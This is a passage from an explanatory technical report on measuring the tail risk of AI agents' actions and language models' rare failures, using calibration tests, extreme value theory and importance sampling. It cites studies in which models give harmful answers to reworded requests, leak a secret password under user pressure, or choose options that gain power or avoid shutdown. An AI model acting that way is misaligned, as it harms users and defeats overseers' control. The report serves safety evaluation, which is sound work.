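The company should therefore repeat the tests separately for payments, stock orders and server changes. Suppose 26 of the 38 losses above $1 million came from server changes, for which the forecasts implied only 5. The ratio of actual to forecast losses is then 5.2 for server changes, with an interval from 3.4 to 7.6. For everything else it is 12/15, or 0.8, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.4. The predictor would have a serious fault in forecasting losses from server changes and no clear fault elsewhere, but the overall ratio of 1.9 would hide this difference.

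The groups should depend only on information available before the action, because grouping by outcome brings back the forecaster's dilemma. Since many groups produce many plots, Allen and colleagues suggest reducing each plot to the largest distance between the combined ratio and the diagonal. In a group with few losses, this distance can be large by chance.

### European rain and snow

Allen and colleagues tested their method on 81,548 one-day-ahead forecasts of rain and snow at 112 stations in central Europe, from 2017 and 2018. They compared four versions of the forecasts:

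- The raw version was a set of 51 runs of ECMWF's weather model. It gives zero probability to any amount above the wettest run. A consequence predictor that simulated 51 possible outcomes of an action would have the same limitation.
- The smoothed version replaced the 51 runs with a logistic distribution that had the same mean and spread.
- Two corrected versions adjusted the mean and spread to remove systematic errors, using 20 years of past forecasts. One had a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavier upper tail.

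The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, and about one measurement in 200 exceeded the highest. The raw forecasts were badly miscalibrated in the tail, and the miscalibration worsened as the threshold rose. Smoothing improved calibration in the tail but seemed to worsen it overall.

Both corrected versions did well on the ordinary PIT check, and the logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better than the GEV version's. But the logistic version's tail was much too light, while the GEV version's curves stayed near the diagonal. Anyone choosing by average score would have picked the logistic version, which was unreliable for heavy rain.

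In the formal tests, every version except the GEV one failed on both frequency and severity at 10 and 15 millimetres, with p-values of practically zero. The GEV version passed the frequency test at 5 and 10 millimetres, with p-values of 0.59 and 0.13, and narrowly failed it at 15 millimetres, with 0.04. It failed the severity test at 5 and 10 millimetres but passed it at 15, with a p-value of 0.83. It may have passed partly because there were fewer cases, since only about 400 measurements exceeded 15 millimetres. The tests also assume that cases are independent, but one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day, so the p-values are probably too small.

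### Training and correcting the tail

Developers can also try to train a predictor to be tail calibrated. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* tests this on three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations, with a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile. Three types of model learned by minimizing the CRPS, either alone or with one of two added terms. One term was a threshold-weighted CRPS. The other was a penalty for tail miscalibration, measured as the average distance between the diagonal and the curve obtained by multiplying the occurrence ratio by the quantiles of the excess PITs.

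The table gives the change in each error on later data, compared with training on the CRPS alone. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| Simple statistical model | Weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural network with a fixed type of distribution | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
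| Neural network with a fixed type of distribution | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative neural network | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
| Generative neural network | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

The 187% increase looks large because the simple model was well calibrated overall to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail improved by more than its overall calibration worsened. Still, the tail penalty made ordinary forecasts less reliable in all three models. The impossibility results show that the weighted CRPS can't guarantee a correct tail, but here it gave much of the improvement with far less harm to ordinary forecasts.

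Penalizing only wrong severities led the networks to greatly over-forecast strong winds, because they made their excess PITs more uniform by moving a large amount of probability above the threshold.

The experiment also included 100 training runs for each type of neural network, with different random starting values. The CRPS and overall calibration hardly varied between runs, but tail calibration varied widely. With the fixed type of distribution, the networks' tails ranged from reasonable to severely miscalibrated. A company that retrains its predictor therefore has to test the tail again, even if the new version's average score is the same.

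Another option is to give extreme cases extra weight in training. According to *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026), this makes a model overestimate the chance of extremes for all inputs, so the model needs recalibration afterwards. A consequence predictor would probably have the same problem if disasters were far more common in its training data than in real use.

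Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, correct the tail of a forecast after training. They divide the possible outcomes into intervals, adjust the forecast severities within each one, and rescale each interval's probability to match how often outcomes fell there. They tested this on German electricity prices, which were negative in about 2% of hours. The method reduced the calibration error for the size of negative prices by more than 90% but made the CRPS about 2% worse. Ordinary recalibration of the whole distribution slightly increased that calibration error.

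For the company, this method would multiply every forecast of a loss above $1 million by about 1.9. The total would then be right, but forecasts for the actions rated safest would still be too low by a factor of 1.8, and those for the two riskiest groups would become too high, because the four groups in the earlier reliability table had occurrence ratios of 3.4, 2.0, 1.0 and 1.2. The method can't usefully correct forecasts of losses above $100 million, because none were observed and matching that frequency would mean forecasting none.

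### Choosing the threshold

Allen and colleagues describe the threshold as a compromise: high enough to represent the tail but low enough to leave enough data. An evaluator can choose it from the forecasts alone, before seeing any outcomes. If a calibrated predictor's forecasts imply 20 losses, between 12 and 29 would occur in about 95% of years, a ratio of actual to implied losses of 0.6 to 1.45. With a twofold underestimate, the count would usually fall outside that range. At a threshold of $4 million, the company's forecasts imply only 5 losses, as in each group of the reliability table, and a twofold underestimate would go unnoticed more often than not. Judging how far results at $1 million apply at $100 million requires extreme value theory.

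The evaluator should fix several thresholds in advance and report the results for all of them, because a developer who could choose afterwards might pick the one whose ratio looks best. Wessel and colleagues used temperatures from 1979 to 2017 to set their thresholds and tested forecasts for 2022.

Thresholds can also differ between cases. A $1 million loss might be routine for a bank but ruin a bakery, so a provider whose agents serve both could set the threshold at a share of each customer's assets. When Allen and colleagues used high percentiles of each weather station's rainfall as thresholds, the forecast frequencies looked more reliable, but the forecast severities were still miscalibrated.

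### Putting harm on one scale

Agents can also injure people, expose private records or cut off services. These harms have no natural common unit, but both tests depend only on the order of the outcomes. If the evaluator replaces every dollar amount with its logarithm, or with any other score that rises with the amount, the same losses exceed the threshold and the excess PITs don't change, although the CRPS can.

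The company therefore needs to rank harms, but doesn't need to put an exact price on an injury or a data leak. It has to decide, for instance, whether exposing 10,000 medical records is worse than losing $2 million, and the predictor has to forecast on the same scale. A scale with a few broad grades would work for the occurrence ratio. In the severity test, however, outcomes in the same grade would be tied, and the evaluator would have to break the ties at random.

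A single scale can also let errors offset one another. If there were more data leaks and fewer injuries than forecast, the overall ratio could still be 1. The evaluator should test each kind of harm separately wherever there are enough cases. Allen and colleagues leave forecasts of several quantities at once to future work and warn that the extremes of a combined measure may not be the ones that matter in practice.

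How people measure the harm also matters, particularly near a high threshold. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard temperature datasets for 2022. One contained 795,818 cases of record heat and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both, and the choice of dataset affected which forecasting model performed best. A company's finance and legal departments could similarly disagree about the cost of an incident. If the legal department's figures put ten of the 38 largest losses below $1 million, the occurrence ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.4, and its interval would include 1.

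## Extrapolating from smaller failures to larger ones

The company has 38 losses above $1 million to learn from and none above $100 million. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate from the smaller losses to the larger ones. For most common distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold roughly follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. If Y is the loss and t is the threshold,

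P(Y > t + x | Y > t) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ is an amount in dollars, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the chance of a loss falls as its size grows. If ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), so every additional σ dollars cuts the chance by the same factor. If ξ is positive, the chance eventually falls only as a power of the amount, so doubling a very large amount quarters the chance when ξ is 0.5 and halves it when ξ is 1.

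In the earlier example, 20 of the company's 38 largest losses exceeded $2 million and 9 exceeded $4 million, which fits a shape of 1 and a scale of $1 million. The table keeps that scale and varies the shape:

| Shape ξ | Chance that a loss above $1 million also exceeds $100 million | Average wait for such a loss, at 38 losses above $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10⁴³ | practically forever |
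| 0.25 | 1 in 440,000 | 11,600 years |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,550 | 67 years |
| 0.75 | 1 in 318 | 8.4 years |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 2.6 years |
| 1.25 | 1 in 48 | 1.3 years |

Even raising the shape parameter ξ from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a $100 million loss 2.7 times more likely. The standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√n, or 0.32 for 38 losses and a shape of 1, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6. In practice, a lower fitted shape usually comes with a larger scale, which somewhat narrows the range of estimates for how likely a $100 million loss is. The predictor's forecasts imply one loss above $100 million every five years, but the company still can't tell from its data whether that rate is too high or too low.

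Hydrologists have often fixed the shape at zero instead of estimating it, which gives the Gumbel model. In December 1999, more than 410 millimetres of rain fell in one day at Maiquetía airport on the coast of Venezuela, almost three times the previous record. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, calculated how often such a day would occur under different models of the earlier annual records. Under the Gumbel model, it would occur once in 17.6 million years. Estimating the shape reduced this to once in 4,280 years. A Bayesian version, which averages over all plausible shapes instead of using only the best-fitting one, reduced it to once in 660 years, because the shapes with heavier tails contribute most of the risk.

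Heavy-tailed models can also overestimate extremes. For San Juan in Puerto Rico, the Bayesian model estimated the once-in-1,000-years daily rainfall at well over a metre, and hydrologists told Sisson and colleagues that such levels might be physically impossible. An evaluator can cut the distribution off at a known maximum, but should be sure that the maximum actually limits the harm. For instance, a $50 million spending limit on an agent doesn't limit the damage from a server change.

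### Forecasting a language model's worst responses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to forecast failures that a developer's tests are too small to reveal. A developer might test a language model on 1,000 queries and see no harmful response, then release it to users who send millions. But a query that drew a harmless response once may draw a harmful one on another attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance of this the query's elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

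ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test set. For each one, they plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high against the score, and they fit a straight line to the points. Extending the line gives, for example, the score that one query in 100,000 would exceed, and converting that score back gives a probability. A straight line on this plot means the scores have a generalized Pareto tail with a shape parameter of zero. The method therefore makes the same assumption as the Gumbel model, but about ψ, and its forecast probabilities can never exceed 1.

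Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%, even though a test of 1,000 queries would be unlikely to include one with a probability much above 10⁻⁴.

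For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so typical queries determine its estimate of the tail. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives a success rate of 86%, but only for forecasts from about 900 queries to 90,000.

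The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, against 2.4 for the baseline. If this average covers the same forecasts as the finding that 72% were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Increasing the test set from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.08 for the baseline.

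The method did better still at forecasting how many queries would exceed a high probability, such as 50%, when too few in the test set did so to count directly. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline. It also worked on a different kind of failure, in which a model answering multiple-choice questions picks an option that gives it more power or helps it avoid shutdown. For this kind of failure, its forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

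Most of the experiments on dangerous topics measured the probability of one fixed sentence, so an equally harmful answer with different wording counted as harmless. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled responses repeatedly and counted any that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When the highest probability was below one half in testing but above it in deployment, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

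Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance of any harmful response instead, using importance sampling to find the rare ones. They had another model reword 309 harmful queries in 25 ways each, and used 30% of the results to predict the worst-case risk among the remaining 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random, so the first group contained other versions of nearly every query in the second. Even versions of the same query can differ greatly in risk. One rewording that was not designed as an attack raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would respond harmfully from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

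Jones and colleagues never tested a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the test set, and they drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. They acknowledge that real users may ask different things, and that attackers adapt.

### Three sources of error

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out mathematically where such forecasts go wrong. One source of error is noise, because the method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but that score's true rarity varies by chance. Noise tends to make the forecasts too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model.

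The other two sources depend on the model. If the tail is curved, a straight-line forecast will be too low where the tail is heavier than the line and too high where it is lighter. The test set may also lack a rare and dangerous kind of input that appears in deployment, which makes the forecast too low. If one action in a million involves such an input, an audit of 100,000 actions has a 90% chance of containing none, but a deployment of ten million actions will contain about ten.

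Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. The score was based on the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the worst cases were higher than forecast. With 44 test prompts, and at the deployment size where each model's forecasts were least accurate, the highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

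The direction of the error depends on what the score measures. In the same collection of conversations, forecasts of the longest responses and of the highest ratings from a toxicity classifier were too high on average, probably because those scores have upper limits and a straight-line forecast can exceed them.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model so that the forecasts become accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the error of the forecast from one to the other. They tried this in two settings designed to make the original forecasts too low. In the first, users tried to get a language model to reveal a secret password. The new method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model simply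 to leak less. In the second, an agent had to cross a grid without falling into traps. The new method cut the error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance cut it by a factor of 15. When the researchers also applied a simple correction to both sets of forecasts, the factors rose to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

Training can also make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one version of the password experiment, training was allowed to raise the risk of individual prompts. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks adjustments that would raise a prompt's risk. On the toxic prompts, the first attempts left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the squared error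 by a factor of 3.2.

### From a model's failures to a predictor's errors

Both papers forecast a model's behavior, which researchers can measure by running the model. A consequence predictor fails when the probability it assigns differs from the true chance of harm, so an evaluator also needs a reference probability, an independent estimate of that chance from simulation or repeated runs.

The method transfers fairly directly when reference probabilities are available. The evaluator takes perhaps 1,000 situations in which the guardrail would release the action, divides each reference probability by the predictor's forecast, and scores each situation by the logarithm of that ratio. The ten highest scores mark the predictor's worst underestimates. Suppose one forecast in 100 is at least 3 times too low and one in 1,000 is at least 10 times too low. If the line stays straight, the factor is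 multiplied by 3.3 with each further tenfold increase in rarity, and one forecast in a million is at least 370 times too low.

The reference probabilities must be precise, because selecting the situations with the highest scores also selects those whose simulations produced unusually many harms by chance. Suppose an evaluator tests one action in each of 1,000 situations, every action has a one in 1,000 chance of harm, and the predictor is exactly right. If the evaluator simulates each action 1,000 times, it will produce one harm on average. But about 19 of the actions will produce four or more by chance, so the predictor will appear to have underestimated the risk at least fourfold in all of the top ten situations. The evaluator can avoid this error by running the highest-scoring situations again and using only the new results.

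An evaluator can also apply extreme value theory to real losses, without a simulator. The evaluator takes each large loss's excess PIT, z, from the severity test. If the forecast severities are right, the values of −ln(1 − z) follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, even if the forecasts differ between actions. Suppose the values average 1.33 for the company's 38 losses. If the predictor gives a loss above $1 million a one in 100 chance of also exceeding $100 million, extending the pattern raises that chance to about one in 32, which would make the forecast about three times too low. But the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 1.0 to 1.9, so the forecast could be right or almost nine times too low. The estimate also assumes that the pattern holds for losses far larger than most of the 38.

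### When large failures have different causes

Extrapolation works only if the largest failures arise in the same way as the smaller ones. Rainfall records often break this assumption because they combine storms of different physical origin. In 1998, Hurricane Mitch sent more than twice as much water into Lake Managua in Nicaragua as any earlier event on record. Using the Gumbel model, Sisson and colleagues calculated that a flood that large would occur once in 823,570 years. When they instead estimated the shape parameter, at 0.21, the result was once in 916 years. The earlier record included a tropical storm that had set the previous maximum in 1982. If the record had covered only ordinary rain, it would have provided little information about hurricanes.

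Many places have no catastrophic storm on record. *Extreme sea levels in the Caribbean* (Martín et al., 2023) used a database of synthetic hurricanes because parts of the region have too few recorded tropical cyclones to estimate their effects. Keellings and Hernández Ayala (2019) found that Hurricane Maria produced Puerto Rico's largest rainfall event since 1956.

The Venezuelan storm came from a cold front that met moist air from the Pacific. In *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, Coles and Pericchi (2003) had already reanalysed the daily rainfall there with separate tails for two seasons, estimating the seasons' dates from the data. Sisson and colleagues repeated the analysis using only data from before the disaster. When they treated the whole year alike, they estimated that a day like the one in 1999 would occur once in 260 years. When they separated the seasons,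 the estimate fell to once in 130 years, or about a one in three chance in 50 years.

The company's losses could easily be a similar mixture. Most payment losses might come from duplicate invoices, each of which costs no more than the largest invoice. A $100 million loss would more likely come from an attacker who takes control of many agents at once, and the company can't estimate how often that happens from duplicate invoices, however many it records.

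Several signs can reveal a mixture. Above a high enough threshold, the estimated shape should stay about the same as the threshold rises, so a steady drift is a warning. A group of top scores well above the fitted line is another, as with the toxic prompts. The evaluator should also read the incident reports and check whether the ten largest losses had the same causes as the next thirty. If they didn't, each cause needs its own estimate, and the evaluator can add up the resulting risks. A result that depends heavily on one case is also suspect. Including the 1999 storm in the Venezuelan data cut the estimate from 130 years to 70.

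None of these checks can detect a cause that is missing from the data. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when test and deployment inputs are almost identical by two standard measures of overall similarity, their worst cases can be arbitrarily different in a large enough deployment. To find missing causes, the company has to analyse how its systems could fail and then test those failures deliberately.

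### When near misses count as evidence

A near miss is a failure that could have caused the full harm but didn't. Suppose the company's agents try to send more than $100 million to the wrong account 200 times in a year, and the bank's checks stop every attempt. If the checks miss one wrong transfer in 1,000, the company should expect 0.2 such losses a year from this cause alone, which is as many as the predictor forecasts from all causes combined.

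The 200 near misses can't establish how reliable the checks are. By the rule of three, 200 successes without a failure show only that the checks miss fewer than 1.5% of wrong transfers. Multiplying by 200 attempts gives an upper bound of 3 losses a year, the same bound the company would get by counting losses and ignoring the near misses. Near misses lower the bound only when there is separate evidence about the remaining step. If the bank had also tested its checks on 3,000 realistic wrong transfers and caught them all, the bound would fall to 0.2 losses a year.

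That calculation is valid only if the test transfers resemble the real ones. An agent that misreads an account number may produce an obvious mismatch that the checks nearly always catch, while an attacker would choose an account that passes them. Even many transfers with misread account numbers would then be poor evidence about transfers to an attacker's account.

The record of near misses must also be complete. If staff report only the ones they notice, a rise in the count may reflect better reporting, and the most dangerous attempts may be those that nobody saw. The company should define a near miss in advance and apply the definition to every transfer. It can then check the predictor on the first step directly, because the predicted probabilities of an attempted wrong transfer should add up to about 200.

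A score that stands in for near misses has to cover every route to the harm. In the password experiment, the score measured only whether a reply would begin with the password. Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model before training, and 388 of them leaked the password. In 170 of those (44%), the password appeared only after the first word or word fragment, so the score could not detect the leak.

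## Producing rare events on purpose to obtain reference probabilities

A company that can rerun a situation in a test environment can produce rare failures itself instead of extrapolating from past ones. Suppose an agent proposes to change a setting on the server that routes payments. Engineers restore a copy of the system to its state just before the change, apply the change, and simulate the next 90 days. They do this 100,000 times, with different random traffic, hardware faults and actions by other agents in each run. If 40 runs end in a loss above $1 million, the reference probability is 0.0004. If 10 of another 100,000 runs without the change end the same way, the change adds about 0.0003 to the probability.

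A reference probability can check a single forecast, whereas real outcomes can only show whether a large group of forecasts was right on average, because each situation happens once.

The evaluator should compare the two numbers on a log scale, by taking log₁₀(forecast/reference). If the predictor says one in ten million and the reference is one in a million, the result is −1, which means the forecast is ten times too low. The plain difference would be 0.0000009, which looks negligible. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, measure the error of rare-event estimates this way but ignore the sign. For a guardrail the sign matters, because underestimates are more dangerous. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use a score that penalizes underestimates more. If p is the reference and q the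 estimate, the penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which comes to 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. On both scales, an estimate of zero has an infinite error.

### What plain sampling costs

With N independent runs and a true probability p, the expected number of harms is Np, with a standard deviation of about √(Np). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(Np). Reducing it to 10% requires 100 expected harms, so the evaluator needs 100 million runs for an event with a probability of one in a million. At one second per run, that would take one computer about three years. An event with a probability of one in a billion would require 100 billion runs.

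Some useful questions take fewer runs to answer. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about a factor of two takes about ten expected harms, or 10 million runs. If 300,000 runs produce no harm, the evaluator can rule out at the 95% level that a forecast of one in a million is at least ten times too low. But a proper test of a predictor needs reference probabilities for hundreds of situations, so even these numbers of runs are often too high.

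### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the event more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let P(y) be the probability that the ordinary simulator produces run y, and let h(y) be 1 if the run ends in harm and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of harm is

p = Σ P(y) h(y).

Now let Q(y) be the probability of the same run in an altered simulator. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) gives

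p = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y).

The right-hand side is an average over runs of the altered simulator, so the evaluator estimates it by adding up the weights P(y)/Q(y) of the harmful runs and dividing by the total number of runs. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered simulator can produce every harmful run that the ordinary one can.

Suppose the server change causes a $100 million loss only if three independent faults occur together, each with a chance of one in 100. The true probability of the loss is then one in a million. The evaluator raises the chance of each fault to 46.4%, so that all three occur together in about a tenth of the runs. Each harmful run gets a weight of (0.01/0.464)³, or about one in 100,000. If 90 of 900 runs end in harm, the estimate is 90 × 0.00001/900, which is one in a million.

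Yang and colleagues give a formula for the error of such an estimate. If r is the share of altered runs that end in harm, and D is the variance of the harmful runs' weights divided by the square of their mean, the squared relative error is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

In the example, r is 0.1, and D is 0 because all the weights are equal. The squared relative error is therefore 9/N, so 900 runs give a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling would need 100 million runs for the same error. If the weights varied enough to make D equal to 1, the evaluator would need 1,900 runs.

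This is an ideal case, because the evaluator knew exactly which faults to make more common. The best possible altered simulator would produce only harmful runs, in the same relative proportions as the original. Its estimate would have no error, but building it would require already knowing p.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches the rare event in stages without changing the simulator's probabilities. Suppose an agent can lose $100 million only if six things happen in order. It misreads an account number, enters it in a payment and ignores a warning. The payment then gets past the company's check and the bank's check, and nobody recalls the money in time. If each stage has a one in ten chance once the previous one has happened, the probability of the loss is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

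The evaluator starts with 1,000 runs, and in about 100 the agent misreads the number. The software saves the simulator's state at that moment in each of those runs, then starts ten new runs from each saved state with fresh random events. About 100 of these 1,000 new runs reach the second stage, and the evaluator repeats the process from there. After six rounds and 6,000 runs, the evaluator multiplies the six observed shares to get the estimate.

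If the runs in each stage were independent, each stage would add 9/N to the squared relative error, where N is the number of runs per stage. The six stages together would add 54/N, so 1,000 runs per stage would give a relative error of 23%. Reducing that to 10% would take 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total. In practice it takes more runs, because those that start from the same saved state resemble one another.

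For the many harms that have no obvious stages, the evaluator can score every run by how close it came to harm and set each threshold so that the worst tenth of the runs pass it. This method works poorly for a harm that gives no warning. If a disk failure can destroy the only copy of the accounts in one step, almost no early runs will include that failure, and selecting runs by score will concentrate the later rounds on other failures.

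### Evidence from language models

Researchers have tested these methods mainly on the outputs of language models. Wu and Hilton set up the first benchmark, using three small models of one to four layers. The rare event was a model choosing a particular token (a word or word fragment) as the most likely to come next, given random input such as hexadecimal digits or English words. They obtained reference probabilities by running 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. The target events had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, too rare for plain sampling to estimate with so few runs. Two versions of importance sampling did best, ahead of methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity.

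The reference probabilities were uncertain, since an event with probability one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. When they repeated the comparison without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events. Their own method, a form of multilevel splitting, was less biased than the best extrapolation method, which tended to overestimate. But the extrapolation method scored better when underestimates were penalized heavily, so an evaluator should choose the penalty before comparing methods.

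Yang and colleagues got better reference probabilities by choosing events whose probabilities they could calculate more directly, such as whether a given word appears in a short passage. At each step of an ordinary run, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Adding up the target word's probabilities until the word appears gives an unbiased estimate, so even runs in which it never appears provide information. For the rarest of these events, the references had relative errors of about 1%.

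They then trained altered copies of two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, to make each event more common, and tested importance sampling on 319 events as rare as one in a billion. For a typical event among the 60 GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates from only 128 runs were within a factor of 15 of the true probability. Training each altered copy took another 38,400 runs. Even counting those, the method needed over 800 times fewer runs than plain sampling for events between one in 100 million and one in ten million. The reduction was at most 11-fold when the event required three words in any order, and for the more common of those events the method needed more runs than plain sampling. An agent's disasters probably resemble these combined events more than the appearance of a single word.

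Angell and colleagues studied a more realistic failure, harmful answers to 313 harmful requests, in five safety-tuned models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%. They also used importance sampling, drawing answers from variants of the models that were more likely to comply and reweighting them to estimate the original models' probabilities. Estimates from 1,000 reweighted answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

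That comparison can't verify the smallest estimates. If a request produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, the ordinary sample would contain one harmful answer on average, and Angell and colleagues left out requests whose ordinary sample contained none. Their estimate of five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4 therefore depends entirely on the reweighting.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also used a less safety-trained variant of Qwen 3 4B, but they extrapolated from it instead of reweighting. They measured how often the model complied with harmful requests at several points between the variant and the original. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly along a straight line, which they extended to the original model. They tested this on requests that the original had refused 100 times in a row, trying to identify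 those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched the AUROC of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs, and it beat importance sampling. But AUROC measures only ranking, so this doesn't show that the estimated probabilities were accurate. Pernice and Aranguri also warn that the straight line may not hold in other settings, a weakness their method shares with extrapolation from top risk scores.

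Importance sampling of this kind requires access to a model's output probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack. Multilevel splitting can work with the answers alone. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a medium reasoning setting, they estimated a 2.3 in 10,000 chance of an answer of at least 6,000 tokens. This took 3,700 runs, a number in which plain sampling would produce fewer than one such answer on average. In four other cases, the method's average estimates agreed with those from plain sampling within the margin of error. They do not claim accuracy for events rarer than those.

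The prompts were artificial strings of tokens generated with the help of a second model. Changing the second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, so the results are not estimates of how often users would see the behavior.

### From misbehavior to consequences

All of these studies estimate how often a model misbehaves rather than what its actions cause. The consequence predictor is given the agent's proposed action and predicts what happens next, so the evaluator has to rerun the environment as well as the model.

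Importance sampling is harder for a simulated company than for a language model's output. A language model assigns a probability to every token it produces, so the weights are easy to calculate. In a simulated company, the evaluator has to supply the probability of each hardware fault, delayed message and human mistake, and also how likely they are to happen together. Angell and colleagues note a simple version of this problem, which is that extending their method to conversations with several turns would require a model of how users reply.

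Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. A test copy of a payment system, for example, should have no access to real accounts, and the agent being tested should be unable to reach anything outside that copy.

### How a reference probability can be wrong

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when a few runs have very large weights. A run's weight is a product over all its steps, so small changes compound. If the altered simulator makes each of 200 steps 5% less likely, a run that takes all those steps has a weight of about 28,500. The evaluator should calculate the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the harmful runs' weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 90 harmful runs of equal weight, it is 90, but if one of them accounts for half the total weight, it falls to about 4 and the estimate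 depends largely on that run. Another good check is to repeat the whole procedure several times, including any search for an altered simulator.

A more serious error occurs when the altered simulator almost never produces one of the routes to harm. Suppose the true probability is one in a million, but the three coinciding faults account for only a tenth of it. The rest comes from a corrupted backup that the evaluator didn't think of, which appears in one altered run out of 100,000. The backup failure has a 99% chance of never appearing in 900 runs. The estimate is then about one in ten million, which is ten times too low, with a reported error of only 10%. In the other 1% of cases, the backup failure appears and its weight is so large that the estimate is about 100 times too high.

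The effective sample size doesn't reveal this error, because the runs that the evaluator did see all have equal weights. Yang and colleagues note that, in their own method, the error from missing routes can be arbitrarily large even when the observed weights look normal. Multilevel splitting can fail in the same way if its score doesn't rise along the missing route.

Running several searches, each starting from a different type of failure, makes it less likely that they all miss the same route. Ordinary runs give an upper bound that doesn't depend on any search. If 300,000 of them produce no harm, the probability of harm by any route, known or unknown, is below one in 100,000 at the 95% level. In the example, the evaluator should report both the estimate of one in ten million for the known route and the bound, which is 100 times higher. The gap between them shows how much risk an undiscovered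 route could add.

Another possibility is to estimate the risk without finding any harmful run. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes analysing which internal conditions would make a model fail and combining their probabilities. In its example, a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once. If each is independently active one time in 100, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a single cause could activate all 20, the probability could be as high as one in 100. At the time, this approach had not outperformed importance sampling in the center's experiments.

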